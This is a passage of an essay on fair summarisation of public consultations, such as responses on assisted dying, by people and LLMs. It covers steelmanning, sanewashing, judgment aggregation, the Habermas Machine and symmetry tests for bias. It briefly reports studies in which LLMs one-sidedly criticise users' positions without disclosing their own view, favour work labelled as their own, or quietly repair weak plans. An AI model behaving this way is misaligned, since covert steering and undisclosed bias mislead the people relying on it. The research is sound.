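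People who recommend steelmanning often cite John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* that everyone should know opposing views in "their most plausible and persuasive form". But Mill wanted people to hear these views from those who sincerely hold them, and he warned against relying on teachers' restatements. He recommended inventing the strongest arguments only when there were no real opponents to supply them. A consultation has plenty of real opponents, so Mill's argument supports quoting an eloquent member of group C more than having an official or an LLM write on the group's behalf.

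In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives four rules for critics, which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport:

1. Restate the other person's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that they say they wish they had put it that way.
2. List any points of agreement, especially unusual ones.
3. Mention anything the other person has taught you.
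4. Only then say a word of criticism.

The last three rules are for someone who is about to argue, and a summariser isn't. The first is more relevant, but if a contributor wishes they had put their view the way the summary does, the summary has changed what they said. The official would then be reading what the contributor might have said with help.

Bensinger thinks steelmanning is useful in some situations but should not be a standard part of arguments. A commenter on his post defends it for philosophy papers, where it matters more whether a conclusion is correct than what the other author really thinks. On that reasoning, steelmanning has no place in a report, whose purpose is to say what contributors think. But an official deciding on a bill also wants to know whether the objections to it are any good, and a badly written objection may contain a good point.

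### One statement in three versions

Suppose one of the 25 people in group C wrote the first of these. The other two are a summariser's versions.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | "It's killing, and killing is WRONG, dress it up how you like. You people should be ashamed." |
| Charitable | "Assisted dying is killing, whatever people call it, and killing a person is wrong even if they ask to die." |
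| Steelman | "The law should protect every life equally. If the state tries to prevent most suicides but helps terminally ill people to die, it treats their lives as less worth protecting, and no safeguard can remove that judgement." |

The verbatim version keeps the anger and the capital letters, and nobody can accuse the summariser of altering the statement. But it also makes the view easy to dismiss, because a hostile reader could point out that the writer probably swats wasps.

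The charitable version prevents that by taking "killing" to mean killing people, which the writer almost certainly meant. It adds "even if they ask to die", which follows from the subject of the consultation. But it leaves out the rebuke to politicians, which was also a value statement.

The steelman gives a minister an argument that many supporters of the bill would take seriously, but the contributor said nothing about equal protection. A minister could answer the steelman's objection by opening assisted dying to everyone, ill or not, since the law would then treat all lives alike. That change would horrify the contributor. A report that attributed the steelman to the contributor would therefore contain a fidelity error.

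*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a similar danger in asking an LLM to steelman a weak plan. The model may fix the gaps without saying so and then approve a plan that nobody proposed. The tutorial recommends asking for the strongest version that the plan's own text supports, with any repairs listed separately. For the statement above, that version would be close to the charitable one.

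The best argument for steelmanning contributors' views is that it helps people who write badly. Readers tend to give fluent writers more attention, as Lynn Sanders warned, so a summariser who improves everyone's case removes some of an educated contributor's advantage. But this may also remove what was distinctive about a statement. In research described by Stanford (2025), people read persuasive messages without knowing who had written them. They found the human messages powerful because of their stories and personal experience, and the LLMs' messages powerful because of their logic and clear facts. If someone opposes assisted dying because of how a parent died, a steelman that replaces the death with a principle will probably lose what they cared about most.

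### Sanewashing

During the 2024 American presidential election, journalists argued publicly about this kind of improvement, which they called "sanewashing". According to CJR, a magazine about the press, the term dates from a 2020 Reddit discussion, where it meant making radical ideas such as defunding the police sound milder. It became widely known in September 2024 through the media critic Parker Molloy's column *How the Media Sanitizes Trump’s Insanity* (Molloy, 2024), which accused political reporters of making Donald Trump's incoherent remarks sound reasonable. One of her examples was a *New York Times* summary of Trump's promise to give Robert F. Kennedy Jr. a role in health policy. It left out Trump's allusion to a conspiracy theory about vaccines and autism. WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, blamed sanewashing on short soundbites and "sensible summaries".

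Some critics thought reporters did this to make the two candidates look balanced. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, blamed a "bias toward coherence", meaning that journalists see it as their job to make sense of things and so find sense where there is none. Goldberg's explanation also applies to summaries of a consultation, because a summariser can make a muddled statement clearer than it was without favouring the contributor.

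The best-known case is Trump's answer to a question about the cost of childcare, which ran to 374 words and was mostly about taxes on foreign goods. The *New York Times* led its report of the event with his plan for an efficiency commission and mentioned the "jumbled and meandering answer" only in the 24th paragraph. In *The media has made Donald Trump look more coherent than he is*, Harrington, Chorazy and Graham compared two of Trump's speeches, including this one, with hundreds of news articles. They found some evidence of sanewashing, but it was inconsistent. Coverage of the economic speech largely ignored the childcare answer, while reporters covering a rally in Pennsylvania were much more likely to discuss an off-colour remark about the golfer Arnold Palmer.

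They also suggest that sanewashing may be an unavoidable result of filtering out what seems less relevant, and that journalists often filter well. The efficiency commission became the Department of Government Efficiency, which helped dismantle the US foreign aid agency. Readers of an article that led with the childcare answer would have learned more about Trump's state of mind but less about what he was going to do.

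The comparison with consultations has a limit. Voters were choosing a president, so how clearly Trump thought was relevant to their choice. An official reading about assisted dying is judging a bill, so it hardly matters how clearly a particular contributor writes. But contributors' anger does matter. If most of group C is furious with parliament, a minister who reads 25 calm sentences about the value of life may wrongly expect opponents to accept the law once it passes.

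Quoting everyone exactly instead can still mislead readers if other summarisers tidy quotations. In February 2026 the *New York Times* printed a remark by the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with every "um" and "ah" left in. In Northeastern University's *Whose Quotes Get Cleaned Up?* (2026), Rahul Bhargava explains that he checked 36,045 quotations from that day's news on 45 American sites and found "um" in eight. Hers was the only one of the eight from a politician. The quotation was accurate but made her look unusually hesitant, because editors normally remove such sounds. One day's news cannot show whether editors tidy some groups' words more than others'. Still, a summariser who corrects group A's spelling but leaves group C's capital letters alone has treated the groups differently, even though each quotation may be defensible.

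### Can a summariser strengthen every side equally?

If a summariser is better at arguing for one side, presenting both in their strongest form will favour that side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using four LLMs and 145 questions with no agreed answer, many of them moral dilemmas. They first recorded which side each model chose when asked repeatedly, then had the models debate. All four were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had chosen. Yet when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. The judges in both tests were LLMs, so it is uncertain which result would hold for human readers.

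Newer models seem more even-handed. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the strongest good-faith argument for each side of 220 contested questions. The answers averaged 3.87 on a scale where 4 means that an answer completely backs the requested side, and the side the model itself had picked made almost no difference. But the LLM judges scored only how strongly each answer backed a side, not how good the argument was or whether people who hold the view would recognise it.

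The models were less even-handed when a user mentioned leaning towards one answer and wanted help thinking the question through. They one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own choice, and in 16% when it matched. In 85% of the critical replies, they did not disclose their own view. Summarising is a different task from arguing or advising, so these results don't settle how the same models would treat the assisted dying statements. They do suggest that explicitly asking for the best case for each side is safer than relying on a model to be fair unprompted.

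Human summarisers may have trouble being fair to people they dislike. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 people debate or write about divisive political issues. Arguing the opposing side reduced participants' hostility on the issue. A summariser who finds group C infuriating could therefore try writing the strongest case for its view, then discarding it before starting the summary. The risk is that this could also shift the summariser's own position, as it did for participants in the study.

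### The ideological Turing test

A summariser who gives up on the strongest version of a view could aim for one that sounds right to the people who hold it. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan suggested a test of this, the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. He suggested it after the economist Paul Krugman said that liberals can explain what conservatives think because they listen to them, a remark Matuschak quotes in *Ideological Turing test*. In Caplan's version, as given in LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests*, he joins five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers question all six for an hour and vote on who is not really a liberal. Krugman then does the same among libertarians.

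In a 1972 study described by Econlib, psychologists asked students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War to write statements they thought a typical supporter and a typical opponent would endorse. Each side rejected more of the statements the other side had written for it than of those its own members had written.

Later results are more encouraging. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, and about half of them were pretending. Another 746 people, paid for correct guesses, tried to pick out the fakes and did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party. A statistical model was right about 70% of the time, so readers missed some differences. The test was easier to pass than Caplan's because readers couldn't ask questions, and most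 Americans have heard both parties' slogans many times. The article also mentions a study in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obama's healthcare law.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of a dispute about Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. An outsider's reason passed if people on that side agreed with it at least as much as with the average reason written by their own side. On vaccines, 54% of outsiders' reasons passed, compared with about 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. These rates are hard to interpret as levels of understanding, because some of each side's own reasons would also have fallen below its average.

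Only 32% of the reasons vegans gave for not being vegan met a fixed standard, which required raters to choose "agree" or "strongly agree". The low rate was not necessarily the vegans' fault, since non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons from other non-vegans.

Before anyone rated the reasons, Brand and colleagues put them into the first person and removed insults, such as a remark about "idiots" in a sentence about people who think vaccines will make them magnetic. The test therefore measured whether people could supply the content of an opposing view, not whether they could describe it respectfully. It also didn't reward the best argument, because the researchers had asked participants what someone on the other side might say. Passing an ideological Turing test depends on sounding like someone in the group, so a brilliant steelman could fail and a crude version could pass if the group's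 members write crudely.

AI developers have adopted the test as a goal. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wants its model to describe each side's views in a way that side would "recognize and support". The accompanying evaluation used an LLM to grade the answers, so it does not show whether people on each side recognised their own views.

An LLM can also sound convincing by being too coherent. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), people judged invented answers to debate questions more authentic than the speakers' real answers. The invented answers also rated higher on coherence and relevance, by a larger margin. Readers who judge by what sounds authentic could therefore prefer the sanewashed version to the real one. Using detection as the test could instead lead to rejecting an accurate sentence,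 because members of group C might recognize an LLM's style. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people could tell LLMs' justifications for moral and other choices from human ones more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time.

### Printing both versions

A summary could quote what people wrote and add a labelled best version. A label such as "a stronger argument for this view, which no contributor made" prevents the false attribution, and the quotation preserves the anger. Including both makes the summary longer. The verbatim statement and its best version total 54 words, so doing the same for all four groups would take about 216, more than twice the limit in the example. Many official reports have room for the extra words.

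Even with the label, a furious quotation next to a polished paragraph may make group C look as if it needed help, especially if the summariser picked the crudest of 25 statements. An added argument also changes what the document is for. Officials who set out to learn what the public thinks would be reading an LLM's version of what the public could have said, and they might remember that better. It seems safer to put the strongest form of every group's argument in a separate briefing on the merits of the bill.

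In the report, the summariser can often quote the clearest statement a member of the group wrote and say how many others made the same point more angrily. This comes closer to what Mill wanted and requires no invention. It works less well for group B, because its five members may not have written a single clear sentence. In that case, the summariser could follow the prompt engineering tutorial's advice and write the strongest version that the members' own words support, listing every repair. For the angry statement from group C, the list would include "even if they ask to die", but the summariser would have to leave out the argument about equal protection.

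## What happens when a summary must speak for the whole group?

A report can leave a disagreement open, but a collective statement attributes each claim to everyone in the group, including those who reject it. The summariser therefore needs a rule for deciding when a view belongs to the group. The obvious rule, majority support, can produce a group view that contradicts itself even if every member's views are consistent.

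### Three residents and two reasons

Suppose a council wants a joint statement on assisted dying from three residents, Ruth, Sam and Tom. All three think the law should allow it if people may choose when to die and the law can prevent pressure on vulnerable people, but not otherwise. They disagree about whether those two claims are true:

| | People may choose when to die | The law can prevent pressure on the vulnerable | The law should allow assisted dying |
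|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A summariser who follows the majority on each reason would write, "We believe that people may choose when to die and that the law can prevent pressure on vulnerable people, so we support assisted dying." One who follows the majority on the verdict would write, "We oppose assisted dying." Including everything a majority accepts would be worse, because the summary would then present the residents as accepting both reasons but rejecting what follows from them. A summariser who reports the residents' views instead of speaking for the group can avoid this problem by writing that two residents accept each reason but only Ruth accepts both.

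The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager found this pattern in courts. Three judges can decide by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, yet also decide by majority that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem a discursive dilemma and give a more extreme example. Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each would agree if they thought the danger was serious, the device worked and the loss of pay was bearable, but each doubts a different one of these. Each reason therefore has the support of two employees, but all three vote no. A group statement based on the majority's reasons would favor buying the device, even though everyone voted against it.

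This could also happen in a consultation. An LLM that builds a collective statement from the most common themes is relying on contributors' reasons rather than their conclusions, so it could reach a conclusion that most of them reject.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. They looked for any rule that turns the members' views into a group view and meets these conditions:

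| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every mix of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which person holds which views |
| Systematicity | The rule treats all claims alike, so two claims with the same supporters get the same result |
| Collective rationality | The group takes a position on every claim, doesn't contradict itself and accepts whatever follows from its views |

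No rule meets all of these conditions when a group of two or more people must judge two separate claims and whether both are true.

Of the three residents, Ruth and Sam believe that people may choose when to die, Ruth and Tom believe that the law can prevent pressure, and Sam and Tom believe that at least one of those claims is false. Each belief has two supporters, so a rule that treats all people equally and all claims equally must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them also leads to one, because a group that takes a position on everything must then accept their opposites. It would hold that people may not choose when to die, and also that both original claims are true. The same pattern can arise in any larger group with an odd number of members. In an even-numbered group, a tie creates the same problem, because a claim and its opposite then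 have equal support.

Later theorems rely on weaker conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes one by Dietrich and List. The theorem assumes that the group's view on each claim depends only on members' views on that claim, and that the group accepts anything its members all accept. If the claims are linked closely enough, the only rule that meets these conditions and always gives a complete and consistent result is to adopt the same person's views every time.

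### What the group can give up

A group can escape the theorem by dropping one of the conditions, and each choice has a cost.

Without universal domain, majority voting gives consistent results whenever the members could stand in a row so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority's views are then those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. Ruth, Sam and Tom can't form such a row. Ruth has to stand at one end because only she supports the law, but Sam would have to be next to her for one of the reasons and Tom for the other. Discussion might change people's views enough to make such a row possible, but List and Pettit don't take this for granted, and a summariser working from written responses can't rely on it.

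Without anonymity, one person can settle any contradiction. Company directors often do this, unless shareholders revolt. An LLM given only the three residents' views and an instruction to write one coherent statement may end up in the same role, but nobody has appointed it and readers can't see how it resolved the conflict.

If the group drops systematicity, it can vote on the reasons and derive the verdict from them. The result is consistent, but someone has to decide which claims are the reasons. As List and Pettit put it, "One individual's conclusion may be another's premise". Tom might be certain that assisted dying is wrong and infer that people may not choose when to die. The statement supports the law if the summariser starts from the reasons and opposes it if the summariser starts from the verdict.

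The group can also leave some claims undecided. With k linked claims, it never contradicts itself if it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For three claims, this means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted claim, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that person's views are consistent. Under this rule, the three residents would accept nothing, because no claim in the table has more than two supporters.

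List and Pettit warn that such a group may often be unable to act. That would be a serious problem for a council, but a summary doesn't have to decide anything. All three residents could sign this statement:

> We think the law should allow assisted dying only if people may choose when to die and the law can prevent pressure on vulnerable people. We disagree about whether both are true.

The council can also see from it what the residents still need to discuss. Giving up completeness therefore seems the best of these options for a summary, unless the council insists on a yes or no.

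### Merging the views before writing

Computer scientists have a method called belief merging for combining sources that contradict one another, such as databases or sensors. For the residents, it would work like this:

1. List every position the group could take without contradicting itself.
2. Measure the distance between each position and each person's views, for example by counting the claims on which they differ.
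3. Combine these distances into one number for each position, for example by adding them.
4. Choose the position with the smallest number.

Four positions are possible. The last two columns show how the totals change if a difference over the verdict counts twice or half as much as a difference over a reason.

| Possible group view | Distance from Ruth | From Sam | From Tom | Total | Verdict counts double | Verdict counts half |
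|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons hold; support the law | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Only the right to choose holds; oppose | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only the prevention of pressure holds; oppose | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Neither holds; oppose | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |

If all differences count equally, the three residents' own views tie and the method gives no answer. If differences on the verdict count double, the group opposes the law, and if they count half, the group supports it. Merging guarantees a consistent statement, but the choice of distance determines what that statement is, much as the measure of loss determined the best summary of the hundred statements.

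The result also depends on how the distances are combined, as it did when the summary was a single number. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, two friends want to give an acquaintance both a book and a dinner, and a third wants to contribute to neither. Minimising the sum of the distances leads to both presents, while minimising the largest distance leads to only one, which leaves all three friends equally dissatisfied.

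*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* tested merging on 914 films from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with about 94 reviews each. An LLM first recorded what each critic thought of seven aspects of a film, such as its plot, script and pacing. A program then found the set of seven verdicts, each favourable or unfavourable, with the smallest total distance from the critics' opinions. Finally, an LLM turned each verdict into a sentence and combined the sentences into a summary.

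Another LLM, GPT-4.1, scored how clearly the summaries expressed disagreement between critics. The small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.18 out of ten when it combined the reviews itself and 6.42 when it wrote up views that had already been merged. Part of this gain came from avoiding complete failures, since the small Llama models sometimes produced program code instead of a summary. GPT-5 scored higher when it combined the reviews itself (6.66) than in a version that merged the views first and then used a similar prompt (5.35).

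The merging also preserved minority views less well than these scores suggest. The program put no constraints on how the seven aspects fit together, so minimising the total distance settles each aspect separately. With yes-or-no opinions, this is majority voting. If 60 of 94 critics like the script, the merged view is that the script is good, and the other 34 opinions are dropped before the LLM writes anything. A sentence such as "The performances are strong but the script is weak" contrasts two aspects of the film, not two groups of critics, and GPT-4.1 may have given credit for it anyway. However, the researchers read the summaries of 50 films themselves and thought that merging reduced the suppression of minority views.

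Film reviews are also an easy case. A critic's opinion of the pacing doesn't follow from an opinion of the visuals, so no discursive dilemma can arise, and nobody has to abide by the result. The method is attractive for a consultation mainly because anyone can inspect the merging rule and argue about it, which is much harder when an LLM combines the views while writing.

### The Habermas Machine

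The Habermas Machine, the best-known system for writing collective statements, searches for wording that people will accept. Google DeepMind researchers named it after Jürgen Habermas's idea that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on British participants, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

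Each participant wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One LLM drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election. Participants then ranked a set of statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, which the participants ranked again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

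In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system's statements with those of human mediators. Participants chose the system's statement over the human one 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training, not professionals. They were promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they had no round of criticism to learn from. The system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

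Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Those two ratings are the most relevant to neutrality, so the human comparison is better evidence that the system wrote well than that it was fairer.

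To measure how the system treated dissent, the researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. Minorities averaged 29% of a group, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, in proportion to their size. The statements revised after the criticisms gave them more than a proportional weight, 0.36. Participants preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time.

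However, a statement's position on a line can't show whether it kept the minority's reasons. A statement in favour of assisted dying could move closer to the opponents if its support were more cautious, without mentioning that some people think taking life is wrong.

The process also changed people's minds. In the first of three main experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no similar change. Across the three experiments, majorities grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and minorities grew in 20% to 26%. In a separate assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

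The researchers found no sign that a slant in the statements caused these shifts. People also commonly change their minds during deliberation. But a council that wants to know what residents thought when they wrote in should not rely on the final statement, because the process may have helped create the agreement that the statement describes.

### Larger groups and stronger objections

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, an LLM that was already dated in 2024, so current models can probably write better statements, but that doesn't settle how to treat a large group fairly. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking the most approval from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. People could also misstate their opinions to shift the result in their favor. And if the model predicts votes less accurately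 for people who write in non-standard English, those people lose influence even though every predicted vote counts equally.

For large groups, they suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at every stage. But each stage could also drop a minority's view or give it too much weight. If simple majorities decided everything, 216 of the 1,000 residents could determine the outcome, provided six of them sat at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine doesn't use simple majorities, so this is a worst case, but dissenters at a table still depend on one short statement to carry their view to the next stage.

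In a paper originally titled *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali doubt that high approval shows much. A statement may win support because it is vague enough to hide the disagreement. Participants in these experiments also had little at stake and were willing to compromise, while in real politics they would quickly work out which side a statement helped. Lazar and Manuali think public debate rarely lacks proposals anyway.

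Their strongest objection concerns the people who lose. After a majority vote, the losers can see how everyone's votes led to the result, which gives them a reason to accept it. They can't see how an LLM turns opinions into a statement, and another run might produce a different one. People would also have an incentive to manipulate the system if the decision mattered.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues cite Lazar and Manuali and accept that the election is fair only if the predicted rankings are accurate. They propose letting people see and correct the predictions. They also say that the system's statements are proposals that people can criticise and reject, not binding policies. This answers part of the objection. Anyone can inspect the election rule, and in the experiments participants ranked the final statements themselves. But they could rank only what the LLM had drafted, so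 someone in group C could still ask why no draft said that taking life is wrong.

Other critics question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that the system misreads Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be designed to end in consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of aggregation all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet may miss the chance to build trust.

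*Habermolt* (2026) instead delegates the deliberation to AI representatives. It argues that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Lazar and Manuali had already objected to this kind of delegation. A representative that works from someone's earlier answers treats that person's views as fixed, and the person never experiences being moved by an opponent. In a collective statement, "we agree" would also describe an agreement that none of the people had reached.

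### When there is no common view

People can share a conclusion without sharing their reasons. Groups A and B might both sign a statement supporting assisted dying alongside good palliative care, though only group B makes its support conditional on the care. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements on a result without agreement on the underlying principle "incompletely theorized". Ruth, Sam and Tom, by contrast, share a principle but not a conclusion. In both cases the group can speak as "we", provided the statement includes only what its members agree on.

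It is harder to tell when people endorse the same sentence but hold different views. All 100 contributors might sign "We want everyone to die with dignity", but group A would probably take this to mean choosing the time of death, and group C to mean good care until a natural death. A summariser could check by asking contributors whether the statement would let a doctor prescribe a lethal drug. If the two groups gave opposite answers, they would have agreed only on the wording, even if every contributor had approved the statement.

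The group can still describe its disagreement. Tessler and colleagues count a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as common ground. The hundred contributors might write, "We agree that nobody should pressure another person to die. We disagree about whether taking life is always wrong and whether a law could prevent such pressure." Everyone could probably sign that, but most of it is a report in the first person, so whoever writes it again faces the choices involved in writing a report, such as whether to give the numbers.

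Organisers can also do without a joint text. On the platform Pol.is, people vote on one another's statements, and the software groups people who vote alike, so officials get a map of the disagreement. Such a map would suit groups A and C better than a sentence beginning "We believe", at least on the question of whether taking life is wrong.

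## Can bias be detected by swapping the sides?

Contributors who disagree about how much space each view should get may still agree that a summariser should treat the two sides alike. A symmetry test checks for equal treatment without anyone having to define the ideal summary. The tester swaps the sides, or changes the statements in a way that should not matter, and checks whether the summary responds as it should.

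If x is the set of statements, S(x) is the summary and g is the change, a summariser passes the test when

```
S(g(x)) = g(S(x))
```

On the left, the summariser works from the changed statements. On the right, it works from the original ones, and the tester then makes the same change to the finished summary. On this definition, the summariser is biased if the two results differ. If g swaps supporters and opponents, each claim about supporters in the original summary should become a claim about opponents. If g only shuffles the list, the summary should stay the same.

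Exact equality is too strict for an LLM, since two runs on the same statements usually produce different wording. The test can instead require that, for every possible summary s, the chance of getting g(s) from the changed statements equals the chance of getting s from the originals. In practice, the tester can run both versions many times and compare measurable features, such as how many words each view gets or how often supporters come first.

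There are at least five such tests:

| Change | What stays fixed | What to measure | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the statements | Every statement, word for word | How well the summary covers each statement | The summariser favours some places in the list |
| Rename the contributors | What they wrote | Content and tone of each view | The summariser judges views by who holds them |
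| Paraphrase, or change the dialect | The meaning of each statement | Whether each view survives intact | The summariser rewards a way of writing |
| Reverse the numbers on each side | The reasons each side gives | How the summary describes majority and minority | A majority on one side gets better treatment than the same majority on the other |
| Exchange the positions | Each person's style, length and place in the list | Space and wording for each position | The summariser favours a position itself |

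Reversing the numbers and exchanging the positions have the same effect if everyone in a group writes an identical sentence, as in the assisted dying example. They differ with real responses, because reversing the numbers means adding and removing statements, while exchanging the positions turns a long, angry statement of support into a long, angry statement of opposition.

### Reversing 60 and 25

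Suppose 25 people now say that people should control their own death, and 60 say that taking life is wrong. Groups B and D stay at five and ten, so the split changes from 65 to 35 in favour to 70 to 30 against. The summary that began "Contributors favour assisted dying by almost two to one" should turn into something like this:

> Contributors oppose assisted dying by more than two to one, 70 to 30. The great majority of opponents, 60 people, believe taking life is wrong. No other reason, on either side, drew even half as many. Another ten worry about pressure on disabled and old people. Only a minority is in favour. Of these, 25 say people should control their own death, and five agree provided palliative care comes first.

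A summariser who writes this has passed. The word "only", which seemed unfair to opponents, now describes the supporters, so it reflects a preference for majorities rather than for assisted dying. Suppose the summariser had instead written, "Contributors remain divided. Although 70 object, 30 make the case for choice at the end of life." Every number would be right, but the summariser would have described a 65 to 35 lead for supporters as nearly two to one and a larger lead for opponents as a division. Someone would have to compare the two summaries to find this fault, because checking either one against its source would not reveal it.

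The summary that began "Contributors disagree sharply" could also pass the swap test, if the summariser always puts the largest group last and stresses how many reasons the others have. The two original summaries lean in opposite directions, but a summariser that applies the same rule to both sides could have written either. The test distinguishes favouring one side from favouring majorities or minorities, but it can't settle whether a summary should favour majorities, which is the earlier dispute about prevalence and equal space.

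### The order of the statements

A consultation may list its responses by date, region or surname, and the order should not affect how well a summary represents them. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, arranged 120 American news articles about abortion into 40 sets, each with one supportive, one neutral and one opposed article of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six possible orders, with instructions to write a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides.

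An article was closer in meaning to the summary when it came first, whatever its stance. The gain was about 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity score with a maximum of 1, and position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. Ma found that order had no significant effect on shared wording or factual consistency. It is hard to say how much a gain of 0.03 changes the text of a summary, so the result shows that order can matter but not that it matters much. Favouring the first article doesn't in itself help either side of the abortion debate, but it would help one side if a website always listed that side first. Ma also describes a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal, in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favour whichever group came first.

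Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found larger effects in 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Five LLMs summarised the debates. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the speech. This method catches errors that ordinary similarity scores mostly miss, such as attributing one speaker's opinion to another.

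Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best. Gemma 3 and Phi-4, two small open models, favoured the end of the debate and left out many speakers in the middle. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. The researchers did not reshuffle the speeches, so part of the pattern could arise because people who open or close a debate say more that belongs in a summary. But the debates themselves can't explain why some models favoured early speakers and others favoured late ones.

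Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers made no significant difference. But the effect of speaking order shrank in all five models when they first summarised each speech separately, then grouped the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and then wrote the final summary. In GPT-5 and the two Claude models, it shrank partly because the earliest speakers were represented less well. Reducing the order effect also revealed a difference between parties in Phi-4 that had been hidden when the model left out so many speakers. Phi-4's summaries, like those of the Claude models, included more of what left-of-centre parties had said.

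The DeliberationBank paper, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, reports that the order of responses had no consistent effect on the summaries from two models. An official can easily check whether order matters for a particular model by shuffling the responses and running it again.

### Who said it

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social care notes about 617 older people in London and made a second version of each, changing only the gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

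Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women in tone, themes or individual words, but Google's Gemma's did. Gemma described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once, and used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It wrote that one man had a "complex medical history", but when the same notes were about a woman, it wrote that she lived alone in a town house. Most of the differences arose because Gemma left out or softened women's health problems, and very few came from invented diagnoses. This could affect whom a care manager decides to help first.

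Rickman also tested three programs for scoring emotional tone on the original notes and their gender-swapped copies, before any model had summarised them. One program scored the two versions differently, so Rickman dropped it. Without this check, Rickman could have mistaken that program's bias for bias in the summarisers.

Care notes are mostly factual, and both models date from 2024. Evidence about opinions comes mainly from studies in which LLMs rate texts rather than summarise them. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' agreement with a statement could depend on whether the prompt attributed it to someone from China, France or the United States. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models gave an average score of about 4.9 to work labelled as their own and 4.5 to work labelled as another's,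 and the true source made almost no difference.

A label can affect how a model rates a text without affecting what it does with the text. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that a model rated answers slightly higher when the prompt attributed them to the model itself, but it corrected every wrong answer in the comparison, whichever label the answer had. An LLM might likewise rate a statement lower because of its author and still summarise it accurately, so the ratings are only a reason to run the test on summaries. Giving the work to people would not necessarily help, because in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), stated sources swayed people's judgements of whether an argument was fallacious more than they swayed LLMs' judgements.

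### How they said it

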